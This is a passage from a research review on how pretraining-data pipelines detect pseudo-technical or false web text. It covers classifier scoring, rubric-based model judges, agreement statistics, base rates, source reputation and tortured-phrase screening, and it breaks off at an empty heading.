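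A more powerful classifier could tell these pages apart, and truth could then affect the score if false pages were rarer in the trusted set than on the web. The ratio is the product of two factors. The first is how much more common the page's style is in the trusted set than on the web. The second, the soundness factor, is how much more common true pages (or false pages, if the page is false) are within that style. If, for illustration, 1% of trusted pages in every style were false, compared with 10% of web pages, a true page would get a soundness factor of 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, and a false page would get 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1.

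| Page | Style factor | Soundness factor | Ratio r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook style, true | 100 | 1.1 | 110 | 0.99 |
| Textbook style, false | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Forum style, true | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Even this ideal classifier ranks a false page in textbook style far above a correct forum post. A real one is worse at detecting truth and also responds to many irrelevant differences. Ostendorff found that the median DCLM score was 0.29 for websites in other languages and 0.0005 for English ones. The classifier was trained on English text, so its scores for other languages are a very poor measure of quality.

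### Better benchmark scores, worse fit to the trusted set

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), first released in October 2025 as "The Data-Quality Illusion", Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues examined how this kind of ranking affects the model trained on the selected text. They used an embedding model to turn each page into 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and trained a logistic regression on these numbers to separate a trusted set from a large web corpus. They then kept the top-scoring fraction k of the web pages and trained models with 350 million parameters for several values of k, always keeping enough text that no page had to be repeated.

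They tried this with five trusted sets and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of grade-school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the selection tightened, except with a set of mathematical web pages, where the tightest selection did worse than a looser one, probably because it was too specialised.

If filtering brought the web pages closer to the trusted set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. For four of the five trusted sets, the loss fell at first as the filtering became stricter, then rose. For two of these, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filtering gave a higher loss than no filtering. The loss kept falling only when ARC-Easy was the trusted set.

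The likelihood ratio, r, explains the U-shaped curve. Above the cut-off, the selected pages follow the distribution of the web, which equals the distribution of the trusted set divided by r. Pages below the cut-off are excluded, so a tight selection drops everything in the trusted set that resembles ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by splitting KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As the selection tightened, the loss kept falling on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. Accuracy still improved because the top tenth was also the part most like the benchmark.

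They conclude that the score captures a limited notion of quality, "closely related to stylistic or domain similarity". Their evidence includes a proposed test of quality, in which a model trained on the cleaner of two datasets should have a lower loss on the dirtier one than a model trained on the dirtier one itself. Datasets that differed in how much scrambled text they contained mostly passed this test, but datasets that differed in classifier score did not.

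This seems a poor test of soundness. A model trained only on correct physics has no reason to predict a crank's next word better than a model trained on cranks' writing, so a perfect filter for truth would probably fail too. The finding about length is more persuasive. Documents in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Retraining it on only the longer OpenOrca documents did not remove this bias, but also matching the lengths of the web examples did. A classifier that learns to separate two collections will use any difference between them, and length was an easy one. None of these experiments used pages labelled true or false, so they bear on pseudo-technical text only by analogy.

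### Educational value

FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, used a rubric instead of the trusted set. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. A small model trained on 410,000 of these ratings then scored all of FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens. Keeping pages that scored at least 3 after rounding left 1.3 trillion tokens. In a comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on the ARC science questions.

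The rubric awards points one at a time to pages that give basic information on an educational topic, introduce concepts from school curricula, are clear and consistent, resemble a textbook chapter, and contain no advertising or overly complex material. The fifth point also requires detailed reasoning and "profound and thorough insights". No point depends on the information being correct. A clear school-level lesson claiming that heat flows from cold to hot could earn four points under this rubric. Although the instructions don't include checking for errors, Llama may have given such pages lower scores anyway, since it has learned a good deal of physics.

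If it did, the small model would have had to learn this from the ratings alone. It is a fixed embedding model with a linear formula on top. The embedding model takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, so a developer who truncates longer pages would never score a false conclusion at the end of one.

Idahl and colleagues call this recipe the dominant approach since 2024, and pipelines from 2025 and 2026 combine it with the older rules and with classifiers like DCLM's. The Nemotron-CC corpus uses several classifiers and sorts pages into five tiers. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) builds filters for other languages on the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and finds only modest differences between the two. Some developers have moved away from a single score. *CuraWeb* rates nine dimensions of quality, and Idahl and colleagues label 18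 properties, including writing quality, reasoning depth and commercial bias, though not factual accuracy. A few rubrics do rate accuracy, including the one for *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, but that rubric combines accuracy with other criteria into a single quality label.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (May 2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how far educational scores depend on presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, telling it to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of each page's original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two related classifiers from Nvidia.

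| Classifier | Average gain | Average after rewriting | Average before |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 0.43 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 0.41 | 1.59 | 1.18 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.30 | 1.49 | 1.19 |

Rewriting raised scores by an average of only 0.3 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but that was enough to let in many pages. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed even though the originals had scored 2 or lower. For comparison, FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas studied. One customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a pass, after rewriting turned "I made this yesterday" into a report on what "a user" had prepared. A lesson on binary code that was already well organised stayed at about 4.2.

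The rubric's developers intended some of this, since the rubric takes points off for disorganised writing and the rewriting made pages tidier. But the labels also seem too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages with the same rubric, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. That gap overstates the problem for typical pages, because the sample came from the pages whose scores had changed most.

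The design is useful because it holds the claims fixed. The rewriting should not have changed whether the claims on a page were true, yet the score still moved. The study did not include the reverse test, which would falsify the claims while keeping the style fixed. If the score fell by much less than 0.3 points in that test, presentation would clearly count for more than truth. A supplement seller could use the same kind of rewriting to get a page of made-up biochemistry past the filter.

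Educational scores measure more than polish. *QuRating* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of texts on four qualities, then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on text sampled for each. Compared with random sampling, choosing text for its polished writing style raised average benchmark accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points, while choosing it for educational value raised accuracy by 1.8 points, to 46.7%. The extra gain must come from the content, but it could be due to the topic or the presence of explanations as easily as their accuracy. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) leaves a similar uncertainty about filters that work across languages, because its classifiers may have learned either an abstract notion of quality or shared formatting such as Wikipedia's markup.

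### Whether the filters remove unsound text by accident

A developer could reply that filters can improve soundness without measuring it, since much unsound text has other faults too. A keyword-stuffed supplement page may break the repetition rules, and an angry letter about Einstein probably looks nothing like Wikipedia. This view partly fits the results of Nait Saada and colleagues, who attribute the benefits of filtering mainly to removing bad pages rather than finding excellent ones.

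There is also a little evidence that a standard filter can catch fluent nonsense. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the pages that their version of a perplexity filter would remove first, which are those with perplexity furthest from the median in either direction. Many of these pages looked like well-formed sentences but meant nothing on a closer reading. This is encouraging for filtering meaningless text, but weaker evidence that the filter would catch a perpetual-motion argument, which makes sense from one sentence to the next and would probably have ordinary perplexity.

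A quality filter can score unreliable news about as highly as reliable news. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from its published description and scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means that the shares of reliable and unreliable articles the filter kept would have differed by at most about two percentage points, wherever a developer set the threshold.

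The same classifier's scores also depended strongly on subject matter. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 0.67 higher than essays on the baseline question. The classifier's scores for essays that human examiners marked high and low differed by less than 0.08.

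These results concern news and exam essays, and the reliability ratings apply to whole outlets, so many articles from unreliable outlets may have been accurate. GPT-3's word-count classifier is also cruder than current ones. Still, unreliable news is a fair stand-in for pseudo-technical text in one respect, because its publishers imitate the form of reliable news. The filter did not appear to separate the two.

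A filter can also raise the share of unsound pages while reducing their number, as probably happened with the harmful ideological pages that Mendu and colleagues counted. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 8.7% of FineWeb's tokens, so the share of pseudo-technical text falls only if the filter keeps less than 8.7% of it. Suppose such text makes up 1% of FineWeb and 20% of it passes because it deals with science and is written like a lesson. The filter removes four fifths of it, but its share of the corpus rises to 1% × 20 / 8.7, or 2.3%. A developer who trains on a fixed number of tokens would then use more than twice as much pseudo-technical text as with unfiltered FineWeb.

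The 20% figure is a guess, but the direction is plausible. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that science pages get some of the highest educational scores, and the FineWeb team found that the classifier reduces the share of business, entertainment and travel pages. The pseudo-technical text that the filters do remove is probably the crudest, so what remains would be harder to recognise.

Researchers could use Essential-Web's public labels to test whether ordinary quality filters let technically flawed pages through. They could run the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers over a sample of its science and mathematics pages, and compare how often each classifier keeps the pages labelled "technically flawed" with how often it keeps the rest.

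## Using models to judge technical correctness

Essential-Web's "technically flawed" label comes from a model judge, a language model that rates documents against a written rubric. A large model can detect errors in physics and medicine, but it costs far too much to run on every page of a crawl. Developers therefore use it to label a sample of pages, then train a much smaller model on those labels, as the FineWeb team did for educational value.

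### From a rubric to billions of labels

Hojel and colleagues describe each step of this method. They began with a rubric of twelve categories, including subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. Correctness has five levels:

| Level | What the page shows |
|---|---|
| Technically Flawed | Serious errors that undermine its content |
| Partially Correct | Some correct material, but with omissions or mistakes in calculation or terminology |
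| Mostly Correct | Correct material with small flaws or incomplete explanations |
| Highly Correct | Precise definitions, clear and accurate explanations, very few errors |
| Exceptionally Correct | Flawless content, precise calculations, formal proofs |

A judge gives each page one level, plus a second if two seem to fit, or marks the page "indeterminate".

Next, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, labelled 104.6 million pages with the rubric in its prompt. Hojel and colleagues used a sample of these pages to train EAI-Distill-0.5b, a model with 0.5 billion parameters. This is called distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. The student receives a page without the rubric and outputs a string of labels that averages 51 tokens, compared with 791 for the teacher's output. It processes about 70 pages a second on one GPU, compared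 with the teacher's 1.4, and it labelled all 23.6 billion pages in about a week on 512 GPUs.

Shortening the output made the student ten times faster, but it also means the student has to grade each page without writing out any intermediate steps. Finding the fault in the perpetual-motion wheel, for example, requires counting the weights on each side. A model this small has probably learned which kinds of page the teacher tends to grade highly, more than how to check them.

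The rubric makes that shortcut easier because it covers the style of expert writing as well as its correctness. A plain, correct explanation of why ice floats would be unlikely to reach the top level because it contains no formal proof. A false page with careful definitions and a numbered derivation has several features of a "highly correct" page.

### What the agreement figures measure

Hojel and colleagues assessed their judges with a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects the agreement between two judges for chance:

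κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the share of pages on which the judges agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping its usual mix. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two judges agree on 77% of pages and chance alone would give 55%, κ is (0.77 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.49.

The reference judges were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each figure below is the average of a model's kappa with each of them. Hojel and colleagues counted any overlap in labels as agreement, because a judge can give two labels. They used 2,017 random pages and a second set of 871 pages with more science and technology (STEM).

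| Model | Correctness, random pages | Correctness, STEM pages | Average of all twelve categories, random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (teacher) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| EAI-Distill-0.5b (student) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

On random pages, correctness had the lowest kappa of the twelve categories for both DeepSeek-V3 and the teacher. Their kappas for a page's broad subject were 0.92 and 0.88, respectively.

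Even the better kappas could come from judges that cannot grade correctness. Suppose 60 of 100 pages have no technical content, and two judges mark all of them "indeterminate". For the other 40, each judge picks at random between "mostly correct" and "highly correct". They agree on the 60 and on about 20 of the rest, so Pₒ is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so κ is (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.64. That is higher than DeepSeek-V3's score on random pages. The real judges were surely better than chance, and their kappas barely fell on the STEM pages, fewer of which should lack technical content. But only a little over half of that set is classed as science or technology, so many pages without technical content may remain.

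The student's kappa is much higher than its teacher's, which is odd because the student was trained only to copy the teacher. On the STEM pages, the student agreed with the reference judges 94% of the time and the teacher 77%, but the agreement expected by chance also rose, from 55% to 78%. Hojel and colleagues explain that observed and chance agreement can both be high when a few labels dominate or the rule for agreement is too lenient. The student may therefore rely heavily on the most common levels. It may also have smoothed out some of the teacher's random errors, which would be a real improvement. In either case, kappa depends little on how the student handles flawed pages. If 1% of the sample were flawed and the student missed every flawed page, it would lose at most one percentage point of agreement, which would lower kappa by about 0.05.

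Models can also agree on a wrong answer, and the paper's comparison with human labels did not cover correctness. Six people labelled 1,150 pages for subject, page type, reasoning depth and education level. On average, each person's labels agreed more with those of two strong models than with other people's. This supports using models as the reference for those four categories. Correctness, however, has a right answer that the labellers may not know, so a useful check would need subject experts, such as a physicist for the physics pages and a pharmacologist for the pages about supplements.

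A training experiment could test the value of the correctness label without relying on agreement. The developer would build two corpora that differ only in whether the filter used the label, train a model on each, and compare the models. Essential-Web does not include this ablation. Its experiments continued training a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens from one filtered dataset at a time. Several of the filters require a high correctness grade, but they also select by subject, page type and depth of reasoning.

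In mathematics and computing, the datasets without the correctness condition scored higher than those with it. The gap was small on GSM8K, a set of school word problems (22.4% against 21.3%), and large on MMLU's computer science questions (47.0% against 29.0%). This is weak evidence against the label, because the datasets without the condition used a second classifier to choose pages and differed in other ways too.

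### Rubrics for logic, reasoning and single lines

*CuraWeb* uses the same method with a different rubric. GPT-4o scored 500,000 pages from 0 to 3 on nine dimensions, giving its reasons before each set of scores, and a student model with 300 million parameters learned to predict the scores in a single pass. Two of the dimensions, logicality and reasoning, come close to measuring soundness. For logicality, a page scores 0 if it has contradictions, fallacies or unsupported claims, and 3 if its claims are well supported and its argument is free of fallacies. Reasoning has a similar scale, but a page can score 0 either for fundamental errors or for containing no reasoning at all, as a list of phone numbers would.

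*CuraWeb* makes little use of either score to remove pages. Its model-based filter has thresholds for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and mostly rejects garbled or fragmentary text. A later step adds up the scores for knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning, but not logicality, and drops pages with a total of 1 or less. A fallacious physics lesson with 0 for reasoning but 2 each for knowledge and education would pass easily. The total also affects how often a page is sampled, so the lesson would appear less often than a sound one with the same other scores.

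Models trained on *CuraWeb* did well on reasoning benchmarks. They scored 8.2% on a cleaned version of GSM8K, compared with 3.8% for models trained on the best of four rival corpora. The *CuraWeb* ablations tested filtering, deduplication and sampling as whole stages, so the gain could have come from better reasoning in the text or just from more mathematics.

The propella-1 models of Idahl and colleagues accept documents of up to about 64,000 tokens, so they can grade the end of a long page as well as the beginning. None of the eighteen properties they grade directly concerns whether the content is true, although the description of "poor" writing quality mentions questionable information. The nearest property is "reasoning indicators", which has five levels from "none" to "analytical". Its rubric lists cues such as "therefore", "lemma" and "QED". Five verbal cues per thousand tokens qualify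 a page for at least the second-highest level, and a proof or derivation qualifies it for the highest. The perpetual-motion argument is a derivation with intermediate steps, so it would qualify. The property is a reasonable way to find text that contains reasoning, but a developer who used it to select good reasoning would also collect crank derivations.

AutoMathText, a 2024 corpus of mathematical text, used an earlier judge with a simpler rubric. A large model answered two yes-or-no questions about each page: does the text show mathematical intelligence, and is it suitable for mathematical education? The score for each question was the model's probability for "yes" divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no", and the page's score was the product of the two. This gives a continuous score without labelled examples, but neither question covers whether the mathematics is right.

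All of these judges grade whole pages, but pseudo-technical text often goes wrong in one place. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) labelled single lines instead. GPT-4o mini went through 20,000 FineWeb documents in batches of up to 15 lines, either marking each line as clean or making up a label for its fault. Its 547 labels became eight categories of low-quality text, such as spam, navigation menus and contact details, plus a ninth for clean lines. Two people reviewed 726 of the labelled lines and agreed with the model fairly well (average kappa 0.70), but they saw its labels first, which probably raised the figure.

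None of the nine categories concerns truth, and the method would need changes to cover it. Henriksson and colleagues reclassified every label that occurred only once as clean, so a one-off label such as "false claim" would have disappeared. Their student model also classifies each line on its own, which is enough to recognise a copyright notice but not a conclusion that contradicts the previous paragraph. One of the low-quality categories is bibliographic references, so a developer who deletes those lines also deletes citations that could help someone check the page.

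### When unsound pages are rare

When unsound pages are rare, a model can judge most pages correctly and still flag mostly sound ones. Suppose 1% of a million pages are unsound, and the model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of sound pages. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 unsound pages and 49,500 of the 990,000 sound pages, so only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged pages are unsound.

The general formula is

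share of flagged pages that are unsound = b·t / (b·t + (1 − b)·f),

where b is the share of all pages that are unsound (the base rate), t is the share of unsound pages that the judge catches, and f is the share of sound pages that it wrongly flags. With the same judge, the result depends heavily on b:

| Unsound pages in the pool | Flagged pages that are unsound |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
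| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

Mendu and colleagues tested a GPT-4o prompt that caught 57% of the toxic ideological pages and, judging from their other figures, wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. If 1% of the pages in a pool were toxic, only about 27% of the prompt's flags would be correct. A model that judges technical correctness may do worse, because technical errors are probably harder to detect than toxic ideological content.

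Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with flagged pages. In the first example, deleting them all would cut the unsound share from 1% to about 0.1% and remove 5% of the sound pages. That could be a good trade, since many pipelines already discard far more than 5%. It would be a bad one if the losses fell on kinds of pages that the corpus has few of, such as the amateur's correct proof in home-made notation or a correct argument against a common belief, both of which look unusual to a judge.

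The table also supports using a judge where unsound text is common. If a developer ran it only on pages about dietary supplements or new kinds of motor, a far larger share of its flags would be correct than if it ran on the whole web. To get even half the flags right on the whole web, at a 1% base rate, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 5% of sound pages to about 0.9%.

A developer could test a judge by planting one false premise in half of a set of expert-approved pages. The share of altered pages that the judge flags estimates t, the rate at which it catches flawed text, and the share of unaltered pages it flags estimates f, the rate at which it flags sound text. Planted errors may be easier to spot than those in real pseudo-technical text, because the rest of the page would contradict them, so this test would probably overestimate t.

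### Confident style and shared errors

*CuraWeb* reports that, across pages, its logicality scores correlate more strongly with writing quality (0.66) than with reasoning (0.56), which suggests that polished writing may affect judgements of logic. Part of the link must be real, because people who argue carefully often write carefully. But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4o, or the student model trained on its scores, rated pages as more logical because they were well written. GPT-4o also classed the calm snippet about Dr Hertel's microwaves as neutral discussion. A rewriting test like Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's could separate the two explanations, but none of the work on correctness labels described here includes one.

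Idahl and colleagues cite evidence that language models also tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own output. A supplement page written by a chatbot could benefit from this bias as well as from its fluent style, and the advantage would grow as chatbots write more of the web.

A judge model also learned much of what it knows from the same web. If almost every page about a branded supplement repeats the seller's biochemistry, the judge has probably learned it too. For example, Claude 3.5 produces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," and it was one of the two reference judges for Essential-Web. A judge that treats the technique as real is unlikely to mark down a paper for using it.

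High agreement between judges can hide errors of this kind. Idahl and colleagues measured their models against Gemini-3-Pro on 3,000 documents, and the largest scored 0.78 out of 1 overall. They warn that a model trained on labels from leading commercial models may share mistakes with the model that grades it, and that only human evaluation would reveal them. Adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If two judges each accept 10% of false pages and their mistakes are independent, both will accept a given false page 1% of the time. If they learned from the same bad sources, the rate could be close to 10%.

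Judges should therefore be better at catching invalid reasoning than obscure false facts. The fault in the wheel argument follows from geometry that is explained correctly many times in every large model's training data. The effect of a little-studied herb on an enzyme can't be worked out from the page, so catching a false claim about it usually requires evidence that neither the page nor the judge contains.

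### Stronger judges and what they cost

Most of these labels come from models that are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and even *CuraWeb*, published in 2026, used GPT-4o. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are much better at following a derivation and ought to catch many more invalid ones. Idahl and colleagues used a reasoning model, Gemini-3-Pro at its high setting, as their reference, but their rubric included no question about accuracy. This work therefore hasn't yet measured how much better reasoning models are at grading the correctness of web pages. Like other models, they would also have learned some false facts from the web.

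Essential-Web's student model used about 90,000 GPU-hours to label 23.6 billion pages, or 3.8 GPU-hours per million pages. The largest propella-1 model, with 4 billion parameters, needs 10.3 GPU-hours per million pages on a different and probably more expensive chip. At an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour, labelling all of Essential-Web would cost about $180,000 with its own student model and nearly $500,000 with propella-1.

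A commercial model is far more expensive. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, priced using Claude Sonnet 5 to classify all 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. They measured $3.42 per thousand documents, including software overhead, and calculated about $0.46 per thousand from token prices alone. At those rates, classifying a corpus the size of Essential-Web would cost between $11 million and $81 million. That covers only the first stage of reading, in which the model saw 400-character snippets. An average Essential-Web page has about 1,000 tokens, roughly ten times as many as an English snippet of that length, and a reasoning model would add the cost of the tokens it generates while reasoning.

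Judging only technical pages would cost much less. At the same rates, classifying snippets of Essential-Web's 116 million mathematical pages would cost between $54,000 and $400,000. Classifying whole pages might cost several times that, which a company training a large model could still afford.

Another option is to have the student flag pages and a larger second judge review only those. In the earlier example, the student flags 5.85% of pages, so the second judge reviews about one page in seventeen. If it has the same error rates as the student and makes its mistakes independently, the share of correct flags rises from 15% to 77%, while the share of unsound pages caught falls from 90% to 81%. If it repeats half of the student's false alarms, only about 25% of the final flags are correct. The second judge therefore needs to differ from the student's teacher, and should preferably be good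 at checking reasoning, where a larger model helps most.

Šuppa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 explore the Slovak corpus as an agent instead of grading every page. In each run, it read up to 300 documents and wrote rules to select pages that looked defective. Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven distinct findings, the largest a machine-generated content farm that made up 5.3% of the corpus. A native speaker who labelled samples without knowing their origin confirmed six of the findings. For the seventh, a supposed farm of machine-translated pages, only 7% of the labelled documents were defective. The rules run over the whole corpus in under a second because they use only web addresses and other stored metadata. An agent of this kind could plausibly find a network of supplement sites, but its rules would miss a single false lesson on an otherwise reliable site.

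## Checking text against sources, citations, facts and proofs

When neither the page nor the judge has the evidence needed to assess a claim, the developer has to find it elsewhere. They can look up who published the page and what it cites, compare its wording with that of genuine research, search other documents for support, or recompute and prove its claims. A page can't pass most of these checks on good style alone, but each check works on only part of the web.

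### Publishers and references

The easiest evidence to use is the reputation of the site, because a developer who has a table of ratings can rate a page with a single lookup. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes how the company NewsGuard has journalists score news domains from 0 to 100. Other organisations keep their own lists. Lin and colleagues merged six such databases into one score for 11,520 news domains. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses their scores, treating domains below 0.33 as unreliable and those above 0.66 as reliable.

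These lists cover news outlets, so they wouldn't include a firm that sells miracle motors. A link graph, which records which sites link to which, could extend the ratings, for example by giving an unrated site the average score of the sites that link to it. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* found that information about connections between domains helps identify unreliable ones, in a sample from the messaging service Telegram. But critics also link to the pages they criticize, so a physics department that links to the motor seller's page to refute it would raise the seller's average.

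A developer could also ask a language model to rate the unlisted sites. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples of Llama 3.3 rating domains it had no prior knowledge of. It rated gooddaytemple.com low, as the human raters did, but its only reason was that it had no data on the site's track record. It rated witneygazette.com medium, while the human raters rated it high, and mentioned the narrow scope of what looked like a local news site. Both reasons would also count against an unknown amateur's site that hosted a correct proof.

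A developer can check whether scientific papers cite retracted work. The Problematic Paper Screener (2021), a website that searches the literature for signs of fraud, compares each paper's references with the Retraction Watch Database. *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025), by the site's creator, reports that more than 764,000 of the 130 million articles the site screens, or about 0.6%, cite retracted work. About 5,000 of them cite at least five retracted papers. A single citation of a retracted paper is weak evidence against an article, since the author may have cited the paper before its retraction or to criticise it.

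A filter that uses retraction notices should also use the reason for each retraction, because a plagiarised paper can still be sound. *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?* (2017) quotes figures for retracted articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Journals retracted 21.3% of them for error, 43.4% for suspected fraud and 24% for plagiarism or duplicate publication.

Checking whether references exist catches a different fault, invented references. Retraction Watch reports that Jessica Waite, an English hospital librarian, could not find two recent references from an article in a Springer Nature journal. She found different articles in the journal issues where they should have been. Software can do much the same check by searching an index of publications for each title. But a real reference may not support the claim it follows, and most web pages cite nothing.

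The main objection to source signals is that they favor reputation over truth. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in a journal from Springer Nature, which any rating of publishers would put near the top, while the amateur's proof would start with no reputation. This objection seems decisive for technical text if a developer deletes pages by source. It has much less force if the developer uses the source only to choose which pages to examine. A judge's flags are much more often correct where unsound pages are common, so a source signal that finds such places would be useful even if it were often wrong about individual sites.

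### Papers that fit no category

The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics, in 1991. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, interviewed him about the software that helps a small staff and volunteer moderators handle 100,000 submissions a year. Ginsparg wanted to sort papers by subject, so he used a naive Bayes classifier, which computes a score for each category c:

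log P(c) + Σ n_w · log P(w | c).

Here P(c) is the share of past papers in the category, n_w is the number of times the word w occurs in the new paper, and P(w | c) is how common that word is in the category's past papers. A paper that uses the word "superconductivity" many times gets a high score in one category and low scores in the others. Occasionally the program could not place a paper in any category, and Ginsparg was surprised to find that these papers were often fringe work.

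A second filter counts only stop words, such as "and" and "that". Ginsparg reduced these counts to two dimensions and found that physics and computer science papers formed separate groups, with some submissions outside both. He called this result "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering" and suggested that researchers pick up a field's way of writing through training and reading, which outsiders don't reproduce.

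Counting words takes very little computation, but the accuracy of the filters is harder to establish. Ginsparg judged that the two filters together spot unclassifiable papers better than some moderators do, but this is his impression rather than a measured error rate. The magazine Nautilus reports that moderators review the outliers instead of rejecting them automatically, and that arXiv turned away less than 1% of submissions over their content in the year before the magazine's 2016 article. A false alarm at arXiv may therefore take up only a moderator's time. A corpus developer who deleted every outlier would lose the protection of that review, and would also have to handle recipes and poems, which don't fit any branch of physics.

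Unusual writing can be sound, and conventional writing can be unsound. Nautilus reports that two students of the physicist Nicolas Gisin argued in a paper that it is impossible to fall into a black hole. The system flagged the paper, a moderator rejected it, and the journal *Physics Letters A* later published it. Ginsparg thought it contained elementary errors, so the rejection may not have kept out good physics, but word counts could not have detected any such errors. Reyes-Galindo also points out that a shared prejudice against some way of writing could reinforce itself, because arXiv updates the filters partly from moderators' decisions, and the moderators see the subject classifier's scores.

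In the other direction, a false paper with normal vocabulary passes, just as a word-count classifier gave the two sentences about heat the same score. *hep-th* (2018) compared the 1,233 titles in viXra's high-energy physics section with those in arXiv's categories, and found that the viXra titles most resembled those in a mainstream particle physics section. This is only suggestive, because the comparison shows which category was closest but not how well the titles fitted it. Full papers also give a classifier far more words to work with than titles do.

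Language models have weakened the method considerably. Ginsparg told Singh (2025) that each paragraph of a model-written paper can look reasonable, and that readers find the fault only when they try to follow the logic. Reviewers half-consciously treat good prose as a sign of good work, but he thinks it could now be a sign of bad work. arXiv's rejection rate has climbed sharply since 2023. Ginsparg is building new detectors that use stop-word patterns, text density and traces of machine translation. These should help moderators decide what to read closely, but they detect machine writing rather than faulty reasoning, and many authors use models only to correct their English.

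### Searching for tortured phrases

The Problematic Paper Screener's best-known search is for tortured phrases, such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". Its page *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* has a downloadable list of 6,545 phrases. A developer could search an entire corpus for them with very little compute.

A single match usually means little. According to the Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, a paper goes on the public list if it contains at least five of the phrases or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". Only 3% of the articles with at least one match are on that list. Cabanac counted nearly 19,000 papers with five or more phrases in January 2025. If the same ratio held then, about 600,000 papers had at least one.

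The search also makes technical mistakes. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the Screener's database search with a new program that matches patterns directly in the text of articles from the publisher Hindawi. Of the first 200 results they examined, 100 were correct, 48 were false alarms and 52 were misses. Special characters caused some of the false alarms, and some misses occurred because the new program skipped figures, tables and references. These numbers measure only whether a listed phrase occurs in an article. People using the Screener must still judge whether the article is fraudulent or wrong.

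That human check is necessary because legitimate papers also quote tortured phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a paper about fraudulent writing, quotes so many that its author expects the Screener to flag it. An automatic filter would delete it along with the papers it criticises.

Coverage depends on who contributes phrases. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) found that only 42 of the 6,545 phrases came from the humanities and social sciences. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, tried to find unlisted phrases automatically. They hid words one at a time and had SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, predict each from its context. If the real word was improbable enough, they flagged the whole noun phrase around it.

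The method found 87% of the tortured phrases, and 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. It caught "width and profundity", missed "convoluted neural system" and wrongly flagged "brain tumor". The test sentences came from a collection built to study paraphrasing software, so the share of correct flags would be much lower on ordinary web pages, where such phrases are rare.

Tortured phrases also come from one generation of paraphrasing software, and Martel and colleagues acknowledge that language models may paraphrase better. Searching for these phrases would therefore be most useful for older paper-mill text, and would miss most text from mills that have switched to chatbots.

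### Checking claims one at a time

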